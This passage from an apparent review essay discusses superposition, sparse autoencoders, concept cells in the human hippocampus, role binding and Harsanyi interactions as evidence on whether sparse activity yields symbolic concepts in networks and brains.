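where Iᵢ is the importance that the researchers assigned to feature i.

When all 20 features were always present, the network used its five dimensions to store the five most important features, one in each, and did not store the other fifteen. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. The most important features were the last to share a dimension. A version without the final ReLU never stored more than five features, however rare they were.

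We can calculate the trade-off by hand for two equally important features and a single dimension. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is present. If the network reserves the dimension for one feature and always outputs the average value for the other, its expected loss is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores the two features in opposite directions, h is x₁ − x₂. ReLU then recovers both values exactly unless both features are present, and the expected loss is p²/3.

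| Chance that a feature is present | Loss with one feature stored | Loss with both in superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

With these weights, superposition gives a lower loss than ignoring a feature when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. For rare features, the loss from ignoring one shrinks in proportion to p, while the loss from interference shrinks in proportion to p², because two features interfere only when both are active.

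The number of features that fit also depends on how rare they are. Elhage and colleagues use a limit from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If each feature is active with probability p, the number of features per dimension can grow at most in proportion to 1/(p ln(1/p)). Reducing p from 1% to 0.1% therefore raises the limit nearly sevenfold.

Networks can also compute with overlapping features. In another experiment, a network with 40 hidden units was trained to calculate the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two ReLU units per feature, so 40 units can handle 20 features. When the features were rare enough, the network handled more features than it had units, with some errors.

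The toy model shows that superposition can arise in training, but not how much real networks use it. Superposition is unavoidable at the output. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that the image classifier ResNet-18 chooses among 1,000 categories using 512 numbers, and that Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096. The evidence is less direct inside a network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that researchers can find a concept's direction, and even steer a model along it, without establishing that the direction overlaps with others.

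### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition by rewriting a list of activations x as a sum of a few features from a larger dictionary. It has two parts. The encoder calculates how active each feature is, and the dictionary supplies the direction dᵢ that each feature adds:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts the encoder weights eᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ to reduce

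|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

This is Olshausen and Field's cost function, with its penalty on activity, applied to a network's activations instead of an image. The main difference is that their model searches for the best activities for each image, while the encoder calculates its activities in one step. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose the encoder, the weaker method, because they worried that a more powerful one might recover features that the model can't use.

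"Towards Monosemanticity" (Bricken et al., 2023) applied dictionary learning to the 512 feed-forward units of a one-layer transformer. Many of these units had no clear meaning. For example, one responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on 8 billion samples of the units' activations, contained many features that were easier to interpret than the units, such as one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences.

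The number of active features depends heavily on the researcher's choices. Many later versions drop the penalty and keep only the k most active features, where the researcher sets k in advance. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained dictionaries of this kind on two large embedding models, which summarise a whole text as one list of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers, so they count active features per text, not per token.

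| Features in the dictionary | Active per text | Share active |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 6.3% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 0.8% |
| 16,384 | 64 | 0.4% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.1% |

The share falls by a factor of 64 even though the underlying models stay the same, so a figure like 0.1% reflects the dictionary at least as much as the model.

### Failures to find a single dictionary

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for spurious cues and to study how models combine concepts, so it matters whether the features belong to the model or only to one training run of the autoencoder. If a model had one true set of features, a good tool should find it every time. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. They paired up the features of two dictionaries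 as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its dictionary directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). In dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. For a smaller model, Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and even across nine dictionaries, about 35% of features appeared in only one.

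Many of the unshared features still had a clear meaning, so each run misses some interpretable features that another run finds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but not a full list of the features the model uses. Autoencoders trained with the activity penalty shared more features across runs than those that keep the k most active features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that older dictionary-learning methods often recover the same dictionary each time, which suggests that part of the instability comes from the autoencoders.

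The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and found that some carried information the smaller ones lacked, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a large dictionary, and many of its features broke down into combinations of simpler ones.

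Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They assume that a model's activations are sums of a few features from a fixed dictionary. They prove that if the data contain enough different combinations of these features, any smaller dictionary that still describes everything exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features as the original. For example, a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might invent one word for the pair. That word saves space until the person has to describe a tree alone. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" then work better, because the person would otherwise need the word for the pair and a second word to cancel the sidewalk.

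This is an argument for premise 2, that sparse systems tend to form symbolic concepts, because it suggests that short descriptions favour reusable parts. But it depends on the parts sometimes occurring separately in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them.

The theory predicts that dictionaries will agree on the most common features, and the tests mostly support this. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method without a sparsity constraint.

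These results conflict less with Paulo and Belrose's than they seem to. Paulo and Belrose compared large dictionaries, which contain many rare features, while Peng and colleagues tracked features from a small dictionary, which tend to be common. The 70% figure also comes from a looser test, because it compares only the dictionary directions, and from models that summarise texts instead of writing them. A core of common features probably recurs, but nobody has a complete dictionary for a large language model.

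### Does the sparsity come from the tool?

If transformers hold sparse features in dense activations, premise 1 (that brains are sparser than transformers) is weaker. A model that needs half or more of the entries in its residual stream could still be using a small fraction of its features. Brains and transformers might then use similarly few features at a time but represent them differently, with features corresponding more closely to individual neurons in a brain and spread across overlapping directions in a transformer.

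Sparse autoencoders are arguably circular evidence that a network's features are sparse, because their designers make them return few active features, either by penalising activity or by fixing the number of active features, k. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) acknowledges that the true features of a real network are unknown, and that its own measure of superposition works only after a sparse autoencoder has extracted some features.

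The penalty can also distort the features. Bricken's thesis describes hundreds of separate features for "the", including one for "the" in physics and another for "the" in mathematics. Having one feature for "the" and another for physics would be more reusable, but representing "the" in physics would then take two active features instead of one, so the penalty may favour the specialised features. Bricken suspects that the model itself also uses specialised features to some extent, because they allow sharper predictions of the next word.

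Peng and colleagues found a similar effect. A general feature for words beginning with "a" was clear in small dictionaries, weaker in medium ones and clear again in the largest. The dip disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest. Limiting the number of active features too strictly can therefore make a sparse code lose general concepts.

Defenders can answer that what the tool finds depends partly on the transformer. The tool isn't trained on how features affect the model's output, yet turning up the Arabic feature made the small transformer write Arabic. Bricken's thesis also compares two transformers trained from different random starting points. The typical feature in one had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the other, compared with 0.46 for the typical unit. An arbitrary decomposition would be unlikely to match so well across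 the two transformers.

This is good evidence that the features reflect something real, but weaker evidence that the model's own code is sparse, because both transformers learned from the same text and the features may partly describe that text. In Patel's interview, Bricken says that finding this would count against the approach. So would finding that representations form a dense, continuous surface on which every point means something, which Bricken thinks is possible for images of handwritten digits. A dictionary would then divide the surface into pieces, and the researcher would choose how many.

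Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tried to get each unit to stand for one feature by making the units themselves sparse, going as far as allowing only one to be active at a time. That rules out superposition, but many units still responded to unrelated things. The researchers explain why with an example of a single on-off unit and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the unit responds to one feature, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the unit responds to two features, the network always splits its prediction evenly between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Language models are trained on this kind of loss, so they do better with a unit that responds to several features. Even the most extreme activity sparsity therefore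 does not guarantee one concept per unit, which counts against the simplest version of premise 2.

### Superposition in brains

Brains may overlap their features too. In the same interview, Bricken says Bruno Olshausen thinks less well-known brain regions do a lot of computation in superposition. Bricken's example is V2, the area after V1. People usually describe V1 as detecting edges but rarely talk about V2, perhaps because nobody has made sense of it. The report of Olshausen's opinion is second-hand, and V2 could be hard to understand for other reasons. Bricken himself argues that brains, like language models, lack the room to represent every rare thing separately.

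Saving energy gives brains a reason to use less superposition. Elhage and colleagues suggest that superposition would probably not be worthwhile in a network that spent computation only on active units. Such a network could replace a unit that carries five features with five separate units, each active a fifth as often, and use the same total computation. Brains only partly meet this condition, because in Lennie's energy budget extra neurons use a lot of energy even when they are silent.

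Some features seem to have their own neurons. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) assumes superposition in neural systems, but notes some partial counter-evidence: the tuning of certain cells, from complex cells in V1 to face-selective cells, is strikingly similar across individuals and species. This fits the toy model, in which the most important features are the last to share a dimension. Edges and faces could have dedicated neurons while rarer features share theirs.

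Mixed selectivity is the evidence researchers cite most often in favour. A neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to combinations of variables, such as a particular picture in a particular task, rather than to a single variable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes recordings from the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and decisions. As the researchers enlarged the population by resampling, the number of independent dimensions in its activity reached the maximum they could detect. In a simulated population with the same noise, where each neuron responded to only one variable, the number stayed below that maximum.

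But mixed selectivity is in one respect the opposite of superposition. Superposition represents many features in fewer dimensions, while neurons with mixed selectivity spread a few task variables over many dimensions, which makes it easier for later neurons to tell combinations apart. The two-way neurons that Karantzas and colleagues found in visual cortex look more like superposition, since they resemble two features stored in opposite directions. However, showing that the features outnumber the dimensions would require counting both in a whole population of neurons.

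Researchers have begun to use sparse features to predict brain responses. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) used brain scans of eight people who listened to 200 sentences. They fed the same sentences to the language model Gemma 2 2B and used a sparse autoencoder to express its 2,304-entry residual stream in terms of about 32,000 features. For each voxel, a small piece of brain tissue in the scan, they selected the features that best predicted its response. Predictions from an average of 18 features per voxel were nearly as accurate as predictions from the whole residual stream.

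The selected features were often the same across people. One that responds to descriptions of scenes was selected for 156 of the 160 voxels that prefer abstract sentences. So the features capture something that brains also track. However, the sparsity came from the autoencoder and the selection method, and a voxel pools the activity of many neurons, so the study does not test whether those neurons use superposition.

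### The cost of interference

Interference can make a network act as though an absent concept were present, or respond too weakly to one that is present. On ordinary inputs these errors are small, because few features are active at once. An attacker can make them large with an *adversarial example*, an input altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong, such as a photograph with faint, carefully chosen noise. In a network with superposition, small changes to many unrelated features can add up to a large change in the feature under attack.

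Elhage and colleagues tested this in their toy model by changing inputs by up to a tenth of the average input's size. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training the network to resist attacks reduced superposition, but eliminated it only when the attacks were unreasonably large, at 80% of the input's size. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on toy models and ResNet-18, and concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. Explanations that do not involve superposition also have support, and Elhage and colleagues decline to guess how much of the problem superposition accounts for in practice.

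Interference can cause errors without an attacker when an input combines features in an unfamiliar way. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* observes that sparsity keeps interference manageable on natural inputs, but not when features appear together in ways the natural data never produce. The toy model makes this problem worse because it tends to give opposing directions to features that never occur together, since interference between them doesn't increase the training loss. If the training data contained no cows on beaches, a network could store "cow" and "beach" in opposing directions. A photograph of a cow on a beach would then weaken both features, and the network could fail on the combination despite having learned each part.

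## What counts as a symbolic concept

Under Premise 2, a symbolic concept must have a stable meaning and combine freely with other concepts. A network that has learned "cow" and "beach" but fails on a cow at the beach does not meet the second requirement. Researchers also use "symbolic" for weaker properties, and a system can have one of these without the others.

| What researchers call symbolic | Test |
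|---|---|
| *Selective unit*: a neuron or unit that stands for one concept | It responds to the concept in every form, such as a photograph or a written name, and to nothing else |
| *Independent factor*: a property that the system represents in the same way whatever else is present | A readout that learned to tell red from blue squares also works on circles |
| *Role-bound symbol*: an item that the system can place in a role and recombine by rule | The system distinguishes "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and can handle a familiar word in a role that is new for it |
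| *Sparse interaction*: a small set of inputs that affect the output jointly | A few such sets predict the output whichever parts of the input one hides |

### Concept cells

The best evidence for selective units comes from people with epilepsy. Surgeons place electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, to find where seizures begin, and researchers can use them to record from neurons there. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded 993 units in eight patients. About a third were single neurons, and the rest were groups of cells that the electrodes could not separate. The researchers first showed each patient about 94 pictures to find some that produced a response, then showed several different pictures of the people, animals and buildings in those.

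Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and these responded to only 2.8% of the pictures on average. Of these, 51 responded equally well to different pictures of the same person or thing. One unit fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and for none of the other 80 pictures. Another responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her, and to the letters of her name. A third responded to the Sydney Opera House and also to the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for it, so its response matched what the patient believed the picture showed.

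These *concept cells* pass the first half of the test, but probably not the second. Eight of the 51 units responded to two different people or things. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that they could test only a tiny share of the concepts each patient knew, in sessions of about half an hour. They still found pictures that activated these cells, which suggests that each cell may also respond to concepts they didn't test. The Aniston unit did not respond to pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, whereas a symbol for a person should remain active when someone else is in view.

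Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, estimated how rarely such cells respond. Using later recordings in which patients saw about 100 pictures, they counted how many neurons responded to none, one, two or more. A model in which all neurons are equally selective fitted these counts very badly. For the hippocampus, a good fit needed two groups: 7% of the cells respond to 2.6% of pictures, and the other 93% respond to only about 0.1%.

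On these figures, a typical picture activates about 0.3% of hippocampal cells, slightly less than the lowest count in macaque visual cortex. A short experiment can also overrepresent the small group. With 100 pictures, a cell in that group has a 93% chance of responding at least once, compared with 10% for a nearly silent cell, so the group would supply about four in ten of the responsive cells despite being only 7% of the population. Even the nearly silent cells need not stand for one concept each, because a cell that responds to 0.1% of concepts would respond to ten in a person who knows 10,000 people, places and things.

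Concept cells can fire without a picture to respond to. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients and found 86 that responded to exactly one picture and to its written name. The researchers chose pictures that had produced responses, so these numbers do not show how common concept cells are. The patients then learned a story built from the pictures and retold it from memory. The cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before their preferred picture appeared, when nothing related to it was on the screen.

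*The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* (Roy, 2017) argues from evidence of this kind that the brain is symbolic. Roy's criterion is that one can interpret a unit's activity without knowing what the other units are doing. Roy also quotes an objection by the psychologist James McClelland that people have useful knowledge of countless narrow classes, such as the particular type of chicken they bought yesterday. It is hard to believe that each has its own neuron. Roy's criterion also doesn't require that units can be combined to express new meanings. A dashboard warning light meets the criterion because its meaning is clear by itself, even though it cannot be combined with other lights to form a sentence.

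### Distributed codes for word meaning

Recordings from people listening to speech look quite different. *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) describes 498 hippocampal neurons in 15 people who listened to 47 minutes of podcasts, containing 7,346 words. The researchers could work out which word a person had heard from the pattern of activity across neurons, and words with similar meanings produced similar patterns. The neurons fell into 13 groups by what they responded to. The words that drew the strongest responses had related meanings in only one group. In eight groups they were as unrelated as randomly chosen words, and in the other four they were even less related. Yan and Hayden take this as support for superposition in the brain.

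They also describe the code as dense, because lifetime sparseness averaged 0.37 on the scale from 0 to 1. This evidence is weaker, because Yoshida and Ohki's mouse data gave nearly the same score for population sparseness even though few cells responded to any one image. Magyar and Collins make a similar point about the human medial temporal lobe, where the ratio a can be as high as 30 to 40% because it mostly reflects differences among weak responses. A neuron could therefore fire weakly for many words and strongly for very few.

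The unrelated words are harder to reconcile with the idea that each cell represents one concept. Some of the disagreement may come from the material, since the picture studies looked for things that each patient's cells responded to, while the podcasts contained whatever words the speakers used. A concept cell for a patient's favourite actress might not respond at all during 47 minutes of podcasts. But the neurons recorded during the podcasts carried more information per word than simulated concept cells did.

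The neurons' preferences also changed from story to story, but the relations between the population's activity patterns for different words stayed much the same. So the stable meaning that premise 2 requires may belong to the pattern across many neurons, even when no single neuron has a stable meaning.

Studies of other tasks have produced mixed results. *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* examined 721 neurons while people remembered pictures from five categories. It reports that the code was spread over many neurons, though each neuron contributed during only a few time intervals. By contrast, *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* found signs of sparse coding, but only for items that people later remembered and that had raised the cells' firing when first shown. The hippocampus may store particular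 events sparsely and represent the meanings of words more densely.

### Independent factors

A system represents colour as an independent factor if it represents colour the same way for squares and circles. Suppose two units represent red as (1, 1) and blue as (−1, −1), and add (0.5, −0.5) for a square or (−0.5, 0.5) for a circle. A red square is (1.5, 0.5), a red circle (0.5, 1.5), a blue square (−0.5, −1.5) and a blue circle (−1.5, −0.5). The two units sum to 2 for anything red and −2 for anything blue. A readout that learns this sum from squares also works on circles, even though both units are active for every object.

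A sparser code can fail the same test. If each combination has its own unit, only one of the four units is active at a time. Training a colour readout on squares fits its weights for the red-square and blue-square units but not for the circle units, so it can't tell red circles from blue ones. Each unit is perfectly selective, and the code is as sparse as it can be with any unit active, but it doesn't represent colour separately from shape.

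Some evidence suggests that independent factors help people reason. In a doctoral thesis on recordings from neurosurgical patients, Courellis (2025) reports that separate ("disentangled") representations of a task's variables emerged in the hippocampus of people who inferred a hidden context. This is a correlation, so the representations could be either a cause or a result of solving the task.

### Roles and rules

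The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn set a harder test in 1988. They argued that thought is *systematic*, meaning that anyone who can understand "dog bites man" can also understand "man bites dog". They concluded that the mind combines symbols by rules that apply regardless of what the symbols stand for, and that a neural network could explain this only by implementing such a system.

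*Symbols and mental programs* (Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues, 2022) also defines a symbol as an item that can enter into syntactic relations with other symbols. It proposes that people nest symbols inside one another to form mental programs. In one experiment it describes, people had to remember the order in which eight points of an octagon lit up. They made errors more than half of the time when the order was irregular, but did much better with a zigzag, which needs only a short program: reflect the point across an axis, move the starting point by one, and repeat four times. The length of the shortest program for a sequence predicted how hard it was. After seeing three to five points of a regular sequence, people could often anticipate the rest.

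Other primates do much worse on such tests. Dehaene and colleagues trained 20 baboons to pick out the odd shape among six. People found this much easier when the other five shapes were squares or rectangles than when they were irregular, but regular shapes didn't help the baboons, even after long training. A convolutional network predicted the baboons' errors well, while predicting educated adults' errors required a model that listed properties such as right angles and parallel sides. Dehaene and colleagues acknowledge some conflicting results from macaques, so the difference between species may not be absolute.

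Concept cells alone do not pass the test of roles. If one cell stands for the dog, another for the man and a third for biting, "the dog bites the man" and "the man bites the dog" activate the same three cells. Making the cells more selective does not help, because the missing information is who does what to whom. Similarly, Niediek and colleagues found that the cells for a story's concepts became active together again during slow-wave sleep, but their firing order did not match the order of the story.

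Other hippocampal recordings suggest where some of the missing information might come from. Neuroscience News' *Hippocampal Cells Track Pronouns to Link Them With People* reports that cells that respond to a particular noun fire again when a reader meets a pronoun that refers to it. This helps establish who "she" is, but not whether she bites or gets bitten. *Attention is all you need (in the brain)* reports that hippocampal neurons also encode the position of words. In English, a word's position often indicates its role, so a population that combined position with meaning could distinguish the two sentences.

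### Binding with vectors

Engineers and cognitive scientists have worked out how a network could bind an item to a role. In the *tensor product* scheme, which Paul Smolensky developed partly in reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn, a sentence becomes

x = Σᵢ rᵢ ⊗ fᵢ

where rᵢ is the list of numbers for a role, fᵢ is the list for the word that fills it, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. Let the biter's role be (1, 1) and the victim's (1, −1), with "dog" as (3, 1) and "man" as (1, 2). The two sentences are then

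dog bites man = (3, 1, 3, 1) + (1, 2, −1, −2) = (4, 3, 2, −1)

man bites dog = (1, 2, 1, 2) + (3, 1, −3, −1) = (4, 3, −2, 1)

A later layer finds the biter by adding the first half of the list to the second half and dividing by two. This gives (3, 1), or "dog", for the first sentence and (1, 2), or "man", for the second. Subtracting instead of adding gives the victim. The same rule works for any word, including one that has never filled the role before. All four units are active in both sentences.

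Binding also works with a sparse code. If the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and each word is represented by a single unit, multiplying words by roles gives each word one unit as biter and another as victim. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, each sentence activates 2 of the 2,000 units. The dense and sparse versions both keep the roles apart because both multiply words by roles. Nobody has established whether the brain does anything similar.

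Language models seem to have learned their own way of handling roles. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied tasks in which a model continues an abstract pattern, such as A-B-A, with arbitrary words in place of the letters. They traced the solution to three groups of attention heads, which are components that run in parallel within an attention layer. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* convert words into abstract variables based on relations between the words, such as whether two are the same. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* predict which variable comes next. In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that belongs to that variable.

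This is good evidence that a transformer can apply a rule to variables even if no one built the variables in. The model carries the information between layers in the residual stream, the densest part of a transformer. But a mechanism for simple patterns does not necessarily explain everything the model does. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) cites the work as a sign that language models may partly encode symbolic logic, though it notes that this is still debated.

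### Interactions between inputs

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University uses "symbolic" in yet another way. The group does not look for concepts inside a network. It hides parts of the input and asks which sets of the remaining parts affect the output jointly. The measure comes from game theory, where John Harsanyi introduced it in 1963. For a set S of input variables, such as words, the *Harsanyi interaction* is

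I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself. The bars give the number of variables in a set, and v(T) is the network's output when only the variables in T are visible.

*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example "he is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Suppose a network scores how likely the sentence is to describe a beginner, and the words other than "green" and "hand" stay visible throughout. The scores below are invented.

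| Visible words | Score v | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −2 | −2 |
| "green" | −1.5 | −1.5 − (−2) = 0.5 |
| "hand" | −1 | −1 − (−2) = 1 |
| both | 3 | 3 − (−1.5) − (−1) + (−2) = 3.5 |

The words have small effects separately and a large joint effect of 3.5, which reflects the idiom. The four interactions add up to the full score of 3. The sum equals the full score for any network, because the formula only rewrites the scores. Li and Zhang recognise the danger that I(S) is "just a mathematical transformation". Ten words have 1,024 subsets, so the rewriting explains something only if most of the interactions are close to zero.

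Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that few interactions matter under three conditions:

1. Interactions among more than a certain number of variables have no effect.
2. The average output never falls as more of the input becomes visible.
3. The average output does not fall too steeply when one hides part of the input. Measured from the score with everything hidden, the output with m′ variables visible must be at least (m′/m)^p times the output with m visible.

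If p is 1, for example, the average output must stay at least half as large when half of the words are hidden. Ren and colleagues measured values of p between about 0.9 and 1.5 in three language models. Under these conditions, the number of interactions that matter grows roughly as a power of the number of variables, while the number of possible interactions doubles with each added variable. The bound becomes much looser if positive and negative interactions nearly cancel.

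The measurements agree with the theory. On sentences with ten selected words, the three models averaged 29, 51 and 30 interactions that were at least 5% as large as the strongest one. About 85% to 90% of the sentences met the second condition. The rest had more interactions that mattered, but still fewer than 100 on average. Li and Zhang found about 20 to 80 such interactions per input in smaller networks trained on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes. Networks trained separately for the same task shared at least half of these interactions, compared with less than 5% for randomly chosen sets.

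In August 2026 Zhang, Ren and Lou brought the theory and experiments together. The average number of strong interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across image classifiers, a shape classifier and language models with up to 14 billion parameters, and did not depend much on a model's size. When the researchers hid different parts of each input, its 100 strongest interactions accounted for about 99.7% of the variation in the output. The proof now assumes that the average output rises smoothly as more of the input becomes visible.

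This sparsity comes partly from the method, as it does with sparse autoencoders. Zhang and colleagues allow OR interactions, which need only one of their variables to be visible, as well as the AND interactions of the original formula. They choose the combination with the smallest total effect that still matches the outputs. This can greatly reduce the number of interactions needed. If a network recognises the sky whenever at least one of ten blue patches is visible, the original formula needs 1,023 interactions of equal size to describe it, while the newer method needs one. But the original formula involves no such choice, and most of its interactions were also weak in the three language models.

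### Rules and shortcuts

A network can follow a simple rule without having sparse interactions. For example, a network with ten inputs might output +1 if an odd number of them are visible and −1 if the number is even. A very short program can do this, and people would call it a rule. But every interaction is nonzero, and the size of I(S) is 2 to the power of the number of variables in S, which reaches 1,024 for all ten inputs. Ren and colleagues accept that interactions are not sparse in such cases, but regard these cases as untypical of classification.

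A spurious correlation can produce extremely sparse interactions. If a network's score for "cow" is 2 when one patch of grass is visible and −2 otherwise, then the patch has an effect of 4 and every interaction that involves another part of the image is exactly zero. A network that recognised the cow by its head, legs and body together would need more interactions, or interactions among more parts, so sparsity would favour the network that relies on the grass.

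Li and Zhang coloured photographs so that birds were always blue and backgrounds always red, and trained three networks to tell them apart. These networks relied mostly on single patches, with weak interactions between patches, whereas networks trained on the original photographs combined patches more. Li and Zhang count this as a failure to learn symbolic concepts, even though each network's output is still a sum of simple interactions. Their definition therefore needs something besides sparsity to exclude shortcuts.

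An obvious test for a symbolic concept is whether it transfers to new data. Zhang and colleagues split one set of images into halves, trained a network on each, and called an interaction generalisable if both networks had it. More than 70% of the effect of single patches was generalisable, compared with about 33% for sets of six. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that networks mainly learn interactions among few variables at first, and add interactions among more variables once they begin to overfit. But if cows stand on grass in one half of the images, they will in the other half too, so both networks could learn the shortcut and this test would count it as generalisable. Exposing the shortcut would require new data without that link between cows and grass.

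### Whether sparsity is necessary or sufficient

| Sense of "symbolic" | Is sparse activity necessary? | Is it sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Selective unit | Yes | No |
| Independent factor | No | No |
| Role-bound symbol | No | No |
| Sparse interaction | No | No |

A unit that stands for one concept must be inactive for almost everything else, so selective units need high lifetime sparseness. But a unit can be inactive most of the time and still respond to several unrelated things, as happened when Bricken and colleagues allowed only one unit to be active at a time.

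Evidence from animals counts against the claim that sparsity is sufficient for role-bound symbols. The lowest counts of active neurons in visual cortex come from macaques, which seem unable to grasp even simple sequential patterns that children notice. A defender of premise 2 could reply that symbols depend on the prefrontal cortex, where activity may be sparser in humans than in monkeys, but recordings so far do not show this.

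The sparsity of a network's interactions does not depend on how many of its units are active, because I(S) depends only on the network's outputs. Two networks that give the same outputs have the same interactions, even if one uses all of its units and the other only a few. Ren and colleagues attribute sparse interactions to the task and reject sparse parameters or features as the cause.

Premise 2 is more plausible if it is about the length of descriptions rather than the number of active neurons. Dehaene and colleagues' programs are short because they reuse a few operations, and their length does not depend on how many neurons carry each operation. In their argument about trees and sidewalks, Peng and colleagues also favour reusable parts because such parts shorten descriptions. However, a preference for short descriptions can also lead a learner to the shortcut of identifying cow pictures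 by their grass, because "grass" is a shorter description than any list of a cow's parts.

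## When a preference for few features removes spurious correlations

A preference for short descriptions can favour shortcuts, such as using grass to recognise a cow, but it can also stop a learner from relying on details that match the answer by accident. If it did this reliably, sparsity could help a learner generalise even without symbolic concepts.

Spurious correlations get into training data in two ways. A *chance correlation* is an accident of a small sample. If a collection has only ten photographs of cows, all ten might happen to have a cloud in the top left corner, but the link will disappear as the collection grows. A *systematic correlation* holds throughout the training data but fails elsewhere. Cows on farms mostly stand on grass, so a rule that uses grass to identify cows is a shortcut, and more photographs from the same farms will not expose it.

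### Chance correlations

With many features and few examples, strong chance correlations are almost certain. Suppose a learner has m examples and n features that have nothing to do with the answer. A typical feature will have a correlation of about 1/√m with the answer, and the strongest of them will have a correlation of roughly

√(2 ln n / m)

With 100 examples and 10,000 features, the typical correlation is 0.1 and the strongest is about 0.4. With 10,000 examples, the strongest falls to about 0.04.

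If one more feature truly predicts the answer, with a correlation of 0.6, a learner that keeps only the strongest feature will almost certainly find it, but a learner that weights every feature by its measured correlation will do little better than guessing. If all the features vary by about 1, the predictive feature contributes about 0.6 to the total for a new example, while the 10,000 features that correlate only by chance add up to a random contribution of about 10.

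The formula also shows why a sparse learner can handle so many features. Going from 10,000 features to 100 million only doubles ln n, so twice as many examples will keep the strongest accidental correlation at the same level.

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved a result of this kind for logistic regression, a method that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

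p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ · x))

Here x is the list of features and θ the list of weights. Training looks for weights that make the correct labels probable while keeping a penalty small. The L1 penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, and the L2 penalty is the sum of their squares. A weight of 1 on a single feature gives a penalty of 1 under both. Spreading that weight over 100 features, at 0.01 each, still gives an L1 penalty of 1 but an L2 penalty of only 0.01. L2 therefore favours small weights on many features. L1 sets many weights to exactly zero, because its penalty grows at the same rate however small the weight is, so a weight stays at zero unless its feature improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

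Ng's theorem assumes that some rule with only a few nonzero weights predicts well. A learner with an L1 penalty can then do nearly as well as that rule, and the number of examples it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. The number of examples grows at most polynomially with the number of relevant features, the size of their weights and the accuracy required.

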